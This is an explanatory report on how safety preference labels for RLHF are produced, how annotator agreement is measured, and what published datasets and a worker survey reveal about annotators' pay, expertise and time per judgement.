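# Annotator pay, expertise and time per judgement in labelling safety preference data

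## How preference labels are made and how agreement is measured

Companies that build AI assistants rely partly on human judgement to make them helpful and keep them from causing harm. They pay people, usually called annotators or labellers, to read two or more responses from a language model to the same prompt and pick the better one. Each choice is a preference label. Developers use large numbers of these labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a second model, called the reward model (or, in some papers, the preference model), to the labels, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

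Annotators differ in their expertise, their pay and the time they spend on each choice. Better-paid, better-qualified and less hurried annotators would plausibly produce better labels, but testing this requires a measure of label quality. Researchers most often use agreement between annotators, which is easy to compute but also easy to misinterpret.

### From a prompt to a reward score

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected preference labels. A crowdworker (someone recruited through an online labour platform or labelling contractor, without a requirement of specialist knowledge) typed a message into a chat window, perhaps a request for advice or for help with a document, and received two responses. The worker picked the more helpful and honest one, marked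 how strong the preference was, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. The researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest marked preference and counted all the others equally, which reduced each remaining judgement to a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The usual way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. The derivation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts by giving each response a positive strength $s$, and supposes that a judge prefers A to B with probability $s_A/(s_A+s_B)$. Writing each strength as $e^r$, where $r$ is the response's score, turns this into

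$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Only the gap between the two scores matters. Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the choices that annotators actually made are as probable as the formula can make them. Nobody ever has to say how good a response is in absolute terms. The assistant then practises on further prompts, and reinforcement learning shifts it towards responses with higher scores. (Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. They depend on the labels just as much.)

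If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, the fitted score gap is about 1, whether the other 27 misread the question, clicked at random or had a considered objection to A. Pooling comparisons from many people therefore does not recover a neutral human preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about the whole method, noting that the resulting score also reflects whom the developers sampled and how they combined the answers.

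### Helpful, harmless and safe

Helpfulness is how well a response does what the user asked, and harmlessness is how far it avoids causing or assisting harm. Each project's instructions define the two terms more exactly, though they may say very little. Bai and colleagues, for example, mostly let their workers interpret both terms as they saw fit. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audited their data and found that workers choosing the more helpful response were told to consider quality, comprehensiveness and factual accuracy, while workers on the harmlessness half of the dataset had to elicit harmful responses without explicit guidelines for what counted as harm.

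A preference label compares responses, while a safety label classifies a single response as safe or unsafe, or by category of harm. Crowdworkers supplied both kinds for *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of questions and answers. They checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe or unsafe, then ranked the answers to each question separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Annotators rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness because the two rankings can conflict when a request is harmful. For example, a user might ask for help planning a bank robbery. Response A declines, and response B gives a workable plan with timings. B is more helpful because it does what the user asked, but A is more harmless. Annotators label A "safe" and B "unsafe". *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses a pair with this pattern to argue for keeping the two rankings separate. A third response,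 C, that gives a vaguer plan would beat B on harmlessness but still be unsafe, so winning a harmlessness comparison does not make a response acceptable. An annotator asked only which response is "better" has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, because no one has specified the balance.

Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by training preference models on one quality alone. These models did much worse than chance at predicting the other. The task design added a difficulty. In the harmlessness half, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the *more* harmful response, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid but few good replies to harmful requests, beyond flat refusals. Early versions asked workers to pick the least harmful response instead, which sometimes confused them because they were also trying to provoke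 harm. Some bad labels therefore result from the task design, and changing the workforce would not prevent them.

### Qualifications, pay and time

"Qualified" can mean that an annotator has a degree, knows the subject, has passed a screening test or has done the work before. A postgraduate annotator holds, or is studying for, a degree above the bachelor's level. A specialist annotator is someone the project chose for professional knowledge of the item's subject, such as a physician for medical questions. A postgraduate need not be a specialist, since a doctoral student in history may know nothing about drug doses. Bai and colleagues invited US workers with the "master" qualification on Amazon's labour platform Mechanical Turk, then kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied. They conjectured that people who write well also judge well, and did not select anyone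 on the quality of their labels.

The right standard depends on what annotators are for. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. First, annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. The best annotator is then the one who most reliably reproduces the designers' verdict. Second, they may supply evidence. If the evidence concerns a fact, such as whether a dose is dangerous, expertise such as a medical degree helps. If it concerns what a community thinks, a representative pool matters more than credentials. Third, annotators may have some authority of their own to decide how the system should behave, which Coyne thinks is plausible only for a random or representative group. A medical degree gives an annotator no extra say in decisions of this kind, such as how blunt an assistant should be.

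Pay comes by the hour or by the piece. Per-item pay is a fixed payment for each completed item or batch, whatever time it takes. The effective hourly wage is total payment divided by the hours actually worked, including unpaid time where anyone knows it. With $r$ for the payment per item, $t$ for the minutes spent on the item and $u$ for the unpaid minutes that go with it, the wage is

$$w = \frac{60\,r}{t+u}$$

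At 50 cents an item, a worker who takes three minutes per item earns $10 an hour, and one who takes five minutes earns $6. If the faster worker also spends an unpaid minute per item waiting or reading instructions, the wage drops to $7.50. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, warns that flat rates can leave slower or more careful annotators with very low wages and reward speed over accuracy. Bai and colleagues faced a version of this problem when workers told them that one kind of model was slow to respond, and they raised the pay for work with that model.

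The formula also gives the time allowed per item from the pay per item and the intended hourly wage. A project that pays 50 cents an item and intends its workers to earn 15 dollars an hour has implicitly allowed two minutes per item. This is a time budget, meaning the time per item that a project expects, pays for or enforces, whereas response time is how long the annotator takes. Both figures need a unit, since an item may contain several pairwise judgements. *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice* (Zhao, 2026) reports that annotators for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking four responses settles six pairs and ranking nine settles 36, so the minutes per item can be much higher than the minutes per pairwise judgement.

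### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that people who guess also agree some of the time: two annotators tossing coins over a two-way choice will match on half the items. Chance-corrected measures subtract that share. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and negative values are worse than chance.

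Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They agree on 20 statements and 50 requests, so raw agreement is 70%. One of them uses "statement" 30% of the time and the other 40%. By chance they would both say "statement" on 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of items and both say "request" on 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so expected chance agreement, $P_e$, is 0.54. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, meaning they achieved roughly a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

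Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more annotators, provided every item has the same number of labels. It counts agreeing pairs within each item (if two annotators out of three pick A, one pair in three agrees) and works out chance from everyone's labels pooled together. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement to expect by chance. Alpha copes with any number of annotators, with missing labels and with ordered scales. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which two observers make ten yes-or-no judgements and agree on six. That sounds respectable, but both say "no" most of the time, and alpha comes out at 0.095. Cohen's kappa for the same ten items is 0.091. (James treats the two measures as equivalent for two annotators with complete data.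 They are close, but alpha pools the two people's labels and kappa keeps them separate.)

When most labels fall into one category, kappa can be low even if raw agreement is high. This matters for safety labels whenever most responses are harmless. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), language models acting as judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether a response was faithful to its sources. But 86% of responses fell into one category, "fully supported". Chance agreement on that category alone is 0.86², or 74%, so kappa cannot be above about 0.40. The same arithmetic applies to human annotators.

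Chance-corrected agreement also depends on the number of options. If all options are equally likely, guessers agree on 50% of two-way choices, 25% of four-way choices and 20% of ratings on a five-point scale. Raw agreement of 61% then corresponds to chance-corrected agreement of 0.22, 0.48 and 0.51 respectively. In *SocialArena* (2026), three people labelled each item with one of four options, and all three matched on 39% of items, where guessing would give 6%. This is equivalent to about 57% agreement between pairs of annotators, which gives a chance-corrected agreement of 0.42 on a four-way task but would give only 0.13 on a two-way task.

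On five-point scales, raw agreement also treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Alpha can give credit for near misses, but the result depends on how much credit it gives. For one set of ratings by four observers, Krippendorff gets 0.74 when treating the scores as unordered names, 0.82 as ranks and 0.85 as evenly spaced numbers. The handling of ties also affects agreement. A project that drops the weakest preferences, as Anthropic did, has probably removed many of the items on which people would disagree. Raw agreement percentages from different datasets should not be compared until the options, the handling of ties and the balance of labels are known.

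### From agreement to accuracy

What most people want to know is how often the labels are right. Under strong assumptions, agreement gives an answer. Let two annotators face a two-way choice, and let each be right with probability $p$, independently of the other. Both are right with probability $p^2$. Both are wrong with probability $(1-p)^2$, and since there is only one wrong answer available, they agree then as well. So the rate of agreement is

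$$a = p^2+(1-p)^2$$

which rearranges to

$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Put in 61%, which is about what the *BeaverTails* crowdworkers managed on harmlessness. The square root of 0.22 is 0.47, and $p$ is about 0.73. If both options come up equally often, kappa is $2a-1$, or 0.22. Kappa in this setting is just $(2p-1)^2$, and the squaring makes annotators look worse than they are: a kappa of 0.22 sounds dismal, while being right nearly three times in four sounds tolerable. They are the same result. (Strictly, a $p$ of 0.27 fits equally well. Two annotators who are usually wrong agree as often as two who are usually right.)

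The derivation assumes that a correct answer exists, that errors are independent, and that the two annotators are equally skilled. All three assumptions are doubtful for value judgements.

A comparison may not have a correct answer. If 73% of people sincerely prefer the franker of two responses and 27% the gentler, two people drawn at random will agree about 61% of the time, and neither is mistaken when they disagree. Here $p$ is the size of the majority. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) add that annotators may not be answering the same question, because "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Some annotators may have no settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues cite decades of survey research in which people who were asked the same political question months apart gave answers close to random, and experiments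 in which people formed a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

Self-consistency is how often an annotator gives the same answer when shown the same item again. It helps to distinguish people with firm opposing views, who repeat their answers, from people who are guessing, who do not. It will not identify someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative", because that person will look perfectly reliable.

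Independence fails when annotators share a bias. Suppose two annotators both pick the longer response on 22% of items and each toss a coin on the rest. They agree on 22% plus half of the remaining 78%, which is 61% again. If length is unrelated to quality, they are right half the time, but the formula puts their accuracy at 73%. Zhao lists preferences for longer and for confident answers among the known biases in this kind of data, and a reward model fitted to such labels learns the bias too. On moral or political questions, the shared influence may be a common background, which is harder to spot than length.

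The accuracy implied by an agreement rate also depends on whether the annotators are equally skilled. If one annotator is a specialist who is right 95% of the time, agreement of 61% implies that the other is right only 62% of the time. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. That means the crowdworkers were right 63% of the time if the researchers' verdict is the standard, as in Coyne's first role, but 75% of the time if both groups are equally fallible. For questions of value, it is unclear what counts as skill, because someone who is good at predicting company policy may be bad at judging what the public thinks.

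The formula also doesn't account for differences in difficulty between items. If 22% of items are so obvious that everyone labels them correctly, and annotators guess between the two options on the rest, agreement is again 61%, but accuracy is also 61%. An accuracy of 0.73 is therefore only one of several consistent with that agreement rate.

### Agreement and good labels

In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) concluded from a study of word meanings that standard agreement measures are neither necessary nor sufficient for a high-quality dataset.

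High agreement doesn't prove that labels are correct, because annotators can all make the same mistake. If a project tells annotators to mark every response that mentions a weapon as unsafe, they will agree almost perfectly, but they will also mark a harmless answer about the Battle of Hastings as unsafe. Many projects guard against careless work by mixing in gold items, whose answers the project has fixed in advance. Gold items measure whether annotators match the designers' answers, so they can't detect mistakes in those answers.

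High agreement is not necessary either. If a correct answer exists and errors are independent, taking the majority of several labels per item can correct individual mistakes, and a statistical model like the one Passonneau and Carpenter used can estimate which annotators should get more weight. Some disagreements also disappear before training, when labels are turned into preference pairs. When the legal reward-model project rebuilt its pairs from each machine judge's labels, 91.7% kept their direction and only 1.2% reversed.

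When annotators are meant to represent a population, the data should record their disagreement. Coyne considers agreement statistics inappropriate in that case. If 27% of the public prefers the gentler response, a dataset in which every annotator prefers the franker one is worse than one that records the split, however high its kappa. This complicates comparisons between specialists and crowdworkers. Specialists may agree more because they know more, but James notes that a homogeneous group of experts can also agree highly because they share the same blind spots. The agreement figure alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

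## What published datasets report about their annotators, pay and time

Agreement rates are easier to interpret when a dataset's creators report who labelled it, what the labellers earned and how long they took. Four well-known projects from 2022 and 2023 disclosed some of this. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, and Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid crowdworkers to red-team the company's models, which means deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). The other two projects are OpenAI's InstructGPT and the BeaverTails dataset, from a team at Peking University.

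Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) hired undergraduates, doctoral students and crowdworkers to check *SAFETUTORS*, a benchmark that tests whether AI tutors undermine their students' learning.

| Project | Annotators | Selection | Pay | Time per item | Missing details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | About 30 regular crowdworkers, plus an occasional pool | Spot-checks of their writing | Per task on Mechanical Turk, hourly on Upwork | None | Dollar rates, time |
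| Ganguli and colleagues, 2022: attacks | 324 US crowdworkers | No test described | $7.50–9.50 per five conversations, or $20 an hour | At most about 6 minutes a conversation, from the stated work rate | Time per comparison |
| Ganguli and colleagues, 2022: reviews | Upwork crowdworkers | Closer working relationship with the researchers | At least $20 an hour | None | Time |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 40 contractors | Test of labelling and writing | None | None | Pay, time |
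| BeaverTails, 2023 | 70 college-educated crowdworkers | Test with a 90% pass mark | $7.02–9.09 an hour | None | Time |
| Hazra and colleagues, 2026: undergraduates | 6 science and mathematics students | 10-item test, 80% pass mark | $5 or $18 an hour (the paper conflicts) | 2.5 or 6 minutes | How they measured time |
| Hazra and colleagues, 2026: postgraduates | 3 doctoral students with teaching experience | Same pass mark | $15 or $25 an hour | None | Time |
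| Hazra and colleagues, 2026: crowdworkers | 24 science graduates | Degree, platform record, same pass mark | $10 or $15 an hour | None | Time |

The pay rates in the 2022 and 2023 rows are no guide to what developers pay in 2026, and newer models have replaced the ones those annotators helped to train. The rows are still useful because the researchers described how they saw workers behave under different kinds of pay.

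### Anthropic's regular workers

Bai and colleagues looked for good writers first among the roughly 20 Mechanical Turk workers who had produced about 80% of the early data, checking their work only lightly. They then recruited freelancers with similarly light checks on Upwork, where clients can easily hire by the hour. This left about 30 "select" workers, half from each platform, who regularly received high-priority tasks and talked to the researchers daily on Slack. A second pool of Mechanical Turk workers mostly did red-teaming, on a less regular schedule. The researchers had also tried the general and international Mechanical Turk workforce and thought its data considerably worse, based on spot-checks rather than a systematic study.

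The researchers also tried to measure label quality more directly by having workers review each other's conversations. As conversations became more sophisticated, the two responses became harder to choose between, so workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Dropping everyone with low agreement would probably have removed some of the people asking the hardest questions. The researchers then considered judging workers by how well they reviewed others, but those scores matched poorly with the researchers' own spot-checks of who held good conversations.

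Bai and colleagues give no dollar rate for Mechanical Turk or Upwork. They aimed to pay well above California's minimum wage, and often gave bonuses to Mechanical Turk workers who ran into technical problems, since workers paid per task earn nothing during delays. The Upwork half of the select group earned an hourly wage.

The two halves of the group were similar in size, but the Mechanical Turk workers produced 80 to 85% of the comparisons in a typical week, or four to six times as many per person. The researchers attribute this to these workers opting into more work and to a pay structure that "incentivized quicker conversations". They also found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour.

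This is weak evidence that per-task pay makes people hurry. Longer hours and faster work both raise output, and the researchers published neither the hours nor the minutes per conversation, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from speed. Workers had also chosen their own platform, and for part of the project the Upwork workers could edit a response as well as choose between two, which presumably takes longer. The claim about quicker conversations is the researchers' interpretation of the difference between the two groups, though a plausible one, since they talked to the workers every day.

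Bai and colleagues' expanded instructions for the helpfulness task asked workers to fact-check specific claims and to be suspicious of web links, because the model often invented them. The researchers did not expect much fact-checking in practice, and they report that workers often preferred responses containing links that didn't work. Opening a link takes a few seconds, but workers paid per task earn nothing extra for doing it. The researchers do not report whether hourly workers checked more often, which would be a good test of the incentive.

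### What a red-teaming comparison paid

Ganguli and colleagues reported what they paid the 324 workers, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork, who attacked Anthropic's models between November 2021 and June 2022. A worker first wrote a short description of the planned attack, then talked to the model, choosing the more harmful of two responses at each turn, and finally rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Mechanical Turk workers received between $7.50 and $9.50 for a task of five such conversations, and Upwork workers received $20 an hour.

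The researchers found that workers could complete at least two tasks an hour, and concluded that the pay met California's minimum wage, which was then $15. Two tasks an hour means ten conversations an hour, or six minutes each. Bai and colleagues put a typical conversation at about four comparisons, which gives

$$\frac{6 \text{ minutes}}{4} = 90 \text{ seconds per comparison}$$

A task of five conversations then contains 20 comparisons, so the pay for each one is

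$$\frac{\$7.50}{20} \approx 38 \text{ cents} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{\$9.50}{20} \approx 48 \text{ cents}$$

These 90 seconds included comparing two responses, writing the next message to the model and waiting for the responses, as well as the description at the start of each conversation and the rating at the end. The comparison alone therefore took less time, perhaps much less, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

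The estimate is sensitive to both the number of tasks completed per hour and the number of comparisons per conversation. The figure of "at least two" tasks an hour makes six minutes per conversation an upper limit. Someone who finished three tasks an hour would have spent four minutes on each conversation and one minute on each comparison, and earned $22.50 to $28.50 an hour. The number of comparisons matters even more. The researchers asked for four turns but did not enforce this, and most conversations had one to four turns. In a two-turn conversation, each comparison took up to three minutes and paid 75 to 95 cents. In a one-turn conversation, the single comparison paid $1.50 to $1.90.

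Ganguli and colleagues put the crowdworkers' pay at no less than $60,000 for a dataset of 38,961 attacks. That is at least $1.54 per attack, roughly consistent with the $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation that the task rates imply. They add that engineering, training and running the models raised the cost at least tenfold. If so, doubling every worker's pay would have added at most about a tenth to the project's cost.

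A Mechanical Turk worker at the stated minimum speed earned $15 to $19 an hour, compared with $20 on Upwork, and could match the Upwork rate by finishing a task in 22.5 to 28.5 minutes instead of 30. Because they were paid a flat rate, Mechanical Turk workers, unlike Upwork workers, could gain by ending a conversation after one turn or thinking less about what to write.

Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers took a shortcut by reusing a template that asked the model for an insulting term for a given group, starting with a given letter. By changing the group and the letter, a worker could produce many attacks with hardly any thought. The researchers attribute this to Mechanical Turk's pay structure, under which people earn more by completing more tasks in the same time.

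They don't report how many attacks used templates, or whether the hourly workers used them less. When they checked their main results for differences between the platforms, they wrote that they had no prior reason to expect the two sets of workers to differ, which seems slightly at odds with the explanation about incentives. The public dataset marks each worker's platform, so someone could count the templates on each, but with only 17 people on Upwork the comparison would be weak. The habits of a few people also strongly affect this data, since about 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, more than 600 each.

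A template attack can still have a correct label, since the worker may well have picked the more harmful response every time. But template attacks make the dataset less varied, and a reward model learns little more from a hundred near-identical insults than from the first few. A measure of label accuracy would not detect this drawback of per-task pay.

Ganguli and colleagues used only Upwork workers for a second job, reviewing 1,000 of the finished conversations, and paid them at least $20 an hour. They chose hourly pay for the reviewers' welfare, because professionals in trust and safety, who handle harmful content at technology companies, had advised them that quotas add to the stress of reading disturbing material. They did not run the same job at a per-item rate, so the project can't show whether hourly pay also improved the ratings.

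Ganguli and colleagues knew little about the expertise of the workers who wrote their attacks. Some conversations asked for instructions for building a bomb or making methamphetamine, and the researchers were not sure that the workers knew enough about weapons or chemistry to judge how dangerous the answers were. Of the 115 workers who answered a survey, 12 had a graduate or professional degree. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not connect anyone's education to the attacks they made.

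### Selecting people by test

OpenAI and the BeaverTails team did what Bai and colleagues decided against, and selected people on their labels.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model responses, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with OpenAI's own answers. They also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored out of seven, with a soft cutoff of six. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. This self-assessment was not scored, and OpenAI describes its final choice of contractors as subjective.

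Nineteen of OpenAI's contractors answered an anonymous survey. Ten had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, seven had a master's and none had a doctorate. Filipino and Bangladeshi were the most common nationalities, at 22% each, and 17% were American. Seventeen of the 19 agreed that their pay was fair and nobody disagreed, but about half of the team did not answer the survey. OpenAI did not publish the pay, and fair pay in Bangladesh could be far below fair pay in the United States. OpenAI did not publish labelling times either, though it presumably had them, because a screenshot of its labelling page shows a running clock.

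OpenAI also hired some labellers from the same suppliers without giving them the test, to see whether the models would please people who had not helped train them. These untested labellers agreed with each other slightly more often than the tested ones did. This gives no evidence that the test made judgements more consistent, though it is also no reason to think the test did harm.

The BeaverTails team selected its annotators much more strictly. It hired through a Chinese labelling company, AIJet Data, and agreed to pay more than the usual market price so that the company could put qualifications first. Of about 200 candidates, 70 were hired. All 70 had a college-level education, had passed the College English Test, and had matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers on a trial set. They worked eight hours a day on weekdays, for an estimated average of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour.

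The BeaverTails annotators earned about half as much in dollars as Anthropic's red-teamers, but more relative to the local minimum wage. Beijing's minimum was $3.55 an hour, so they earned between 2 and 2.6 times the minimum, while a red-teamer working at two tasks an hour earned between 1 and 1.3 times California's. Comparing pay with the local minimum wage is a better way to judge whether a job attracts well-qualified people, but the dollar amount is more useful for working out what a label costs the developer.

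Although these annotators were well paid and carefully selected, the researchers rejected every batch of labels in the first two weeks. AIJet's own checkers inspected each batch, and the researchers then sampled at least 10% of it and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels. The problem was mostly how the question was set up. Annotators had to decide in one step whether an exchange was harmful and how the responses ranked, and they disagreed with the researchers on points such as whether a factually wrong answer counts as harmful. The team then moved to its two-step procedure, in which annotators assign harm categories first and rank the responses afterwards.

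Over two months, agreement between annotators and researchers rose from between 60 and 70% to around 90%. The team credits the new procedure with an increase of about 15%. The annotators were also gaining practice and discussing difficult cases with the researchers almost daily, so the figures cannot isolate the procedure's effect. But the team reports no change in pay or recruitment during this period. Clearer questions, practice and feedback seem to have been enough to bring the labels up to a standard the researchers accepted.

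Like gold items, a test of this kind measures only how well annotators agree with the researchers. The BeaverTails team said it did not require agreement above 90% partly because doing so could pass on its own biases.

### Undergraduates, doctoral students and crowdworkers

Hazra and colleagues built a benchmark of student questions meant to tempt an AI tutor into bad teaching. In one, a student struggling with a sum about the price of socks begs the tutor to just give the answer. A language model helped generate the questions, and people then checked them in three stages.

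Six undergraduates, two each in mathematics, physics and chemistry, judged whether the questions were scientifically sound and realistic. Three doctoral students, each with at least two years of teaching experience, judged whether each question posed the intended risk. Twenty-four crowdworkers from the research platform Prolific, all with a science or technology degree, did a simplified version of the doctoral students' task. All annotators had to score at least eight out of ten on a qualification test. Six of seven undergraduates, all three doctoral students and 24 of 33 crowdworkers passed.

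The paper's recruitment section gives hourly pay of $5 for undergraduates, $15 for doctoral students and $10 for crowdworkers. Its ethics section gives $18, $25 and $15, respectively. The wording in the ethics section is ambiguous, and its figures might be recommended minimums for each region rather than actual pay. The two sections conflict either way, because $5 is below a minimum of $18.

The undergraduates took about 2.5 minutes to check a single question and about 6 minutes to check a longer conversation. These checks would cost 21 and 50 cents at $5 an hour, or 75 cents and $1.80 at $18 an hour. The amount of work is also uncertain. According to the main text, each of the six undergraduates checked 150 single questions and 100 conversations, which would take about 16 hours each and produce 1,500 labels in total, but a summary of the annotation effort lists 3,000. Readers therefore can't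 work out what each undergraduate earned, even though the paper reports pay, time and workload.

If the first set of rates is right, a doctoral student earned three times as much as an undergraduate. The two groups answered different questions, so the gap doesn't measure how much more an expert is paid for the same judgement. The doctoral students and the crowdworkers had more similar tasks, but the crowdworkers got plainer definitions and fewer categories. Comparing any two of the groups therefore can't separate the effects of expertise, pay and task difficulty, which also limits what can be concluded from their agreement rates.

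All three groups went through worked examples and a pilot round before starting. Hazra and colleagues paid the doctoral students extra for these sessions but mention no such payment for the other two groups. If those groups trained unpaid, their effective hourly wage was lower than the stated rate, and the reduction was larger for shorter jobs.

None of this checking produced a preference label. Hazra and colleagues came closest to ordinary safety labelling in a separate exercise, in which two doctoral students marked 900 single responses and 300 conversations from AI tutors as safe, unsafe or unsure. Safety labels from postgraduates would be useful to compare with crowdworkers' labels, but the paper doesn't report what the students were paid or how long the labelling took.

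### Stated rates and actual time

The hourly figures from these projects were worked out in different ways. Workers on Upwork received $20 an hour however fast they worked. The $15 to $19 an hour for red-teamers on Mechanical Turk applies only to those who completed exactly two tasks an hour. The BeaverTails figure is an estimated average. Hazra and colleagues based their crowdworkers' rate on the median completion time, so if each person received the same fixed payment, about half earned less than that rate because they took longer than the median.

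With a fixed payment, any mistake about time becomes a mistake about pay. Suppose a project wants to pay $12 an hour, expects its task to take 15 minutes and therefore offers $3. If the task really takes 23 minutes, annotators earn

$$\frac{60 \times \$3}{23} \approx \$7.83 \text{ an hour}$$

The project can keep reporting $12 in good faith if nobody times the work. If a $7.50 red-teaming task overran by the same proportion, it would take 46 minutes instead of 30, and the wage would fall from $15 an hour to $9.78, well below California's minimum.

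Overestimating how long a task takes matters more for label quality than underestimating it. A worker who finishes a $3 task in five minutes instead of the budgeted 15 earns $36 an hour, but the dataset's documentation will still show 15 minutes of attention. Some of these workers are just quick, while others have found a template they can reuse. A time budget is therefore poor evidence of how carefully anyone read the responses, and only recorded response times can provide the missing evidence.

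### How often papers report pay and expertise

Published research often omits details like these. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) surveyed papers from 2018 to 2025 in the main publications of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation" and found 1,603 papers with usable descriptions of human annotation. Because one paper may use several groups of annotators for different jobs, they counted each job separately, for a total of 2,667 annotation tasks.

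These papers often report recruitment, expertise and the amount of annotation, but they often omit pay, training, language proficiency, demographic background, how disagreements were handled and agreement figures. These omissions are especially common in studies where people evaluate a model's output, the kind of annotation closest to preference labelling.

Reporting has improved over the period but remains uneven. In 2022 the ACL's reviewing system introduced a responsible research checklist, partly to make papers more transparent. The checklist may have helped, but other habits in the field were changing at the same time, so the trend alone can't show that it did.

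A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted the information from the papers, so individual entries contain errors. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had people code 41 papers by hand, covering 72 annotation tasks. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.606 between the model and the agreed human answers, and 0.585 among the human coders. Neither figure is high. Academics reading the same paper often disagreed about who had annotated what, which is a sign of how unclear the descriptions are. The broad pattern across thousands of tasks should be more reliable than any single entry. A comparison with randomly chosen papers, to check whether the search terms had favoured papers by researchers who take annotation seriously, found mostly modest differences in no consistent direction.

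The hand coding also gives a small example of what highly educated annotators cost. The 12 coders were two professors, two postdoctoral researchers, six doctoral students and two master's students. Kunilovskaya and colleagues value the coders' time at about €6,300, or roughly €88 for each of the 72 tasks. At least two people looked for 26 details in each task, so the work was far slower than picking the better of two responses.

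The survey by Kunilovskaya and colleagues does not cover reports that companies release on their own, such as the two from Anthropic. It lists ten details that papers should report for every annotation task, including expertise, education, pay and the number of items, but not time per item. A paper could therefore report all ten, including the exact payment per item, and readers still could not calculate the hourly wage.

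## What annotators and investigators say about pay and time limits

Annotators know how long their work takes and which hours go unpaid, so they can fill some of the gaps that dataset papers leave. The most detailed recent account from the United States is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. AWU-CWA is a branch of the Communications Workers of America that organises people who rate Google's products. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them.

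The respondents included search quality raters, language model evaluators and internet safety evaluators, as well as content writers, and the published figures don't separate results by job. The respondents worked for 28 contracting firms that supply these workers to technology companies, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

### Wages and unpaid hours

Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which would come to $22,620 a year. Part-time employees had a median wage of $14.60 an hour. Full-time employees and independent contractors both had a median of about $21, but the contractors have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime.

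Many also spent time at their computers waiting for tasks to appear. Two-thirds waited at least three hours a week and 26% more than eight, while only 30% received any pay for it. Someone with 29 paid hours at $15 and three or eight unpaid hours of waiting would have an effective hourly wage of

$$\frac{29 \times \$15}{29+3} \approx \$13.59 \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{29 \times \$15}{29+8} \approx \$11.76$$

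The first figure is already below Missouri's 2025 minimum wage of $13.75. These figures are illustrations, because the published results don't connect each person's wage to their waiting time. Only 22 respondents had worked out their own effective wage, and 73% of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage for some period. People who suspect they are underpaid are probably more likely to calculate it, so that percentage can't be extended to everyone else.

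About a quarter of respondents trained without pay, including 56% of the independent contractors, and 53% took unpaid tests to qualify for work. One worker pointed out that people can pass such a test and then get no work. Screening annotators by test can therefore be cheap for a project, because candidates aren't paid for their time.

The authors recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, after a pilot with union members. The introduction to the questionnaire, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, told people that the results would support organisations that build worker power. Dissatisfied workers had more reason to answer, and this can change the results a lot. Suppose that 20% of all raters have some complaint, and that they are four times as likely as the others to take part. Their share of the respondents would then be

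$$\frac{0.2 \times 4}{0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 1} = 50\%$$

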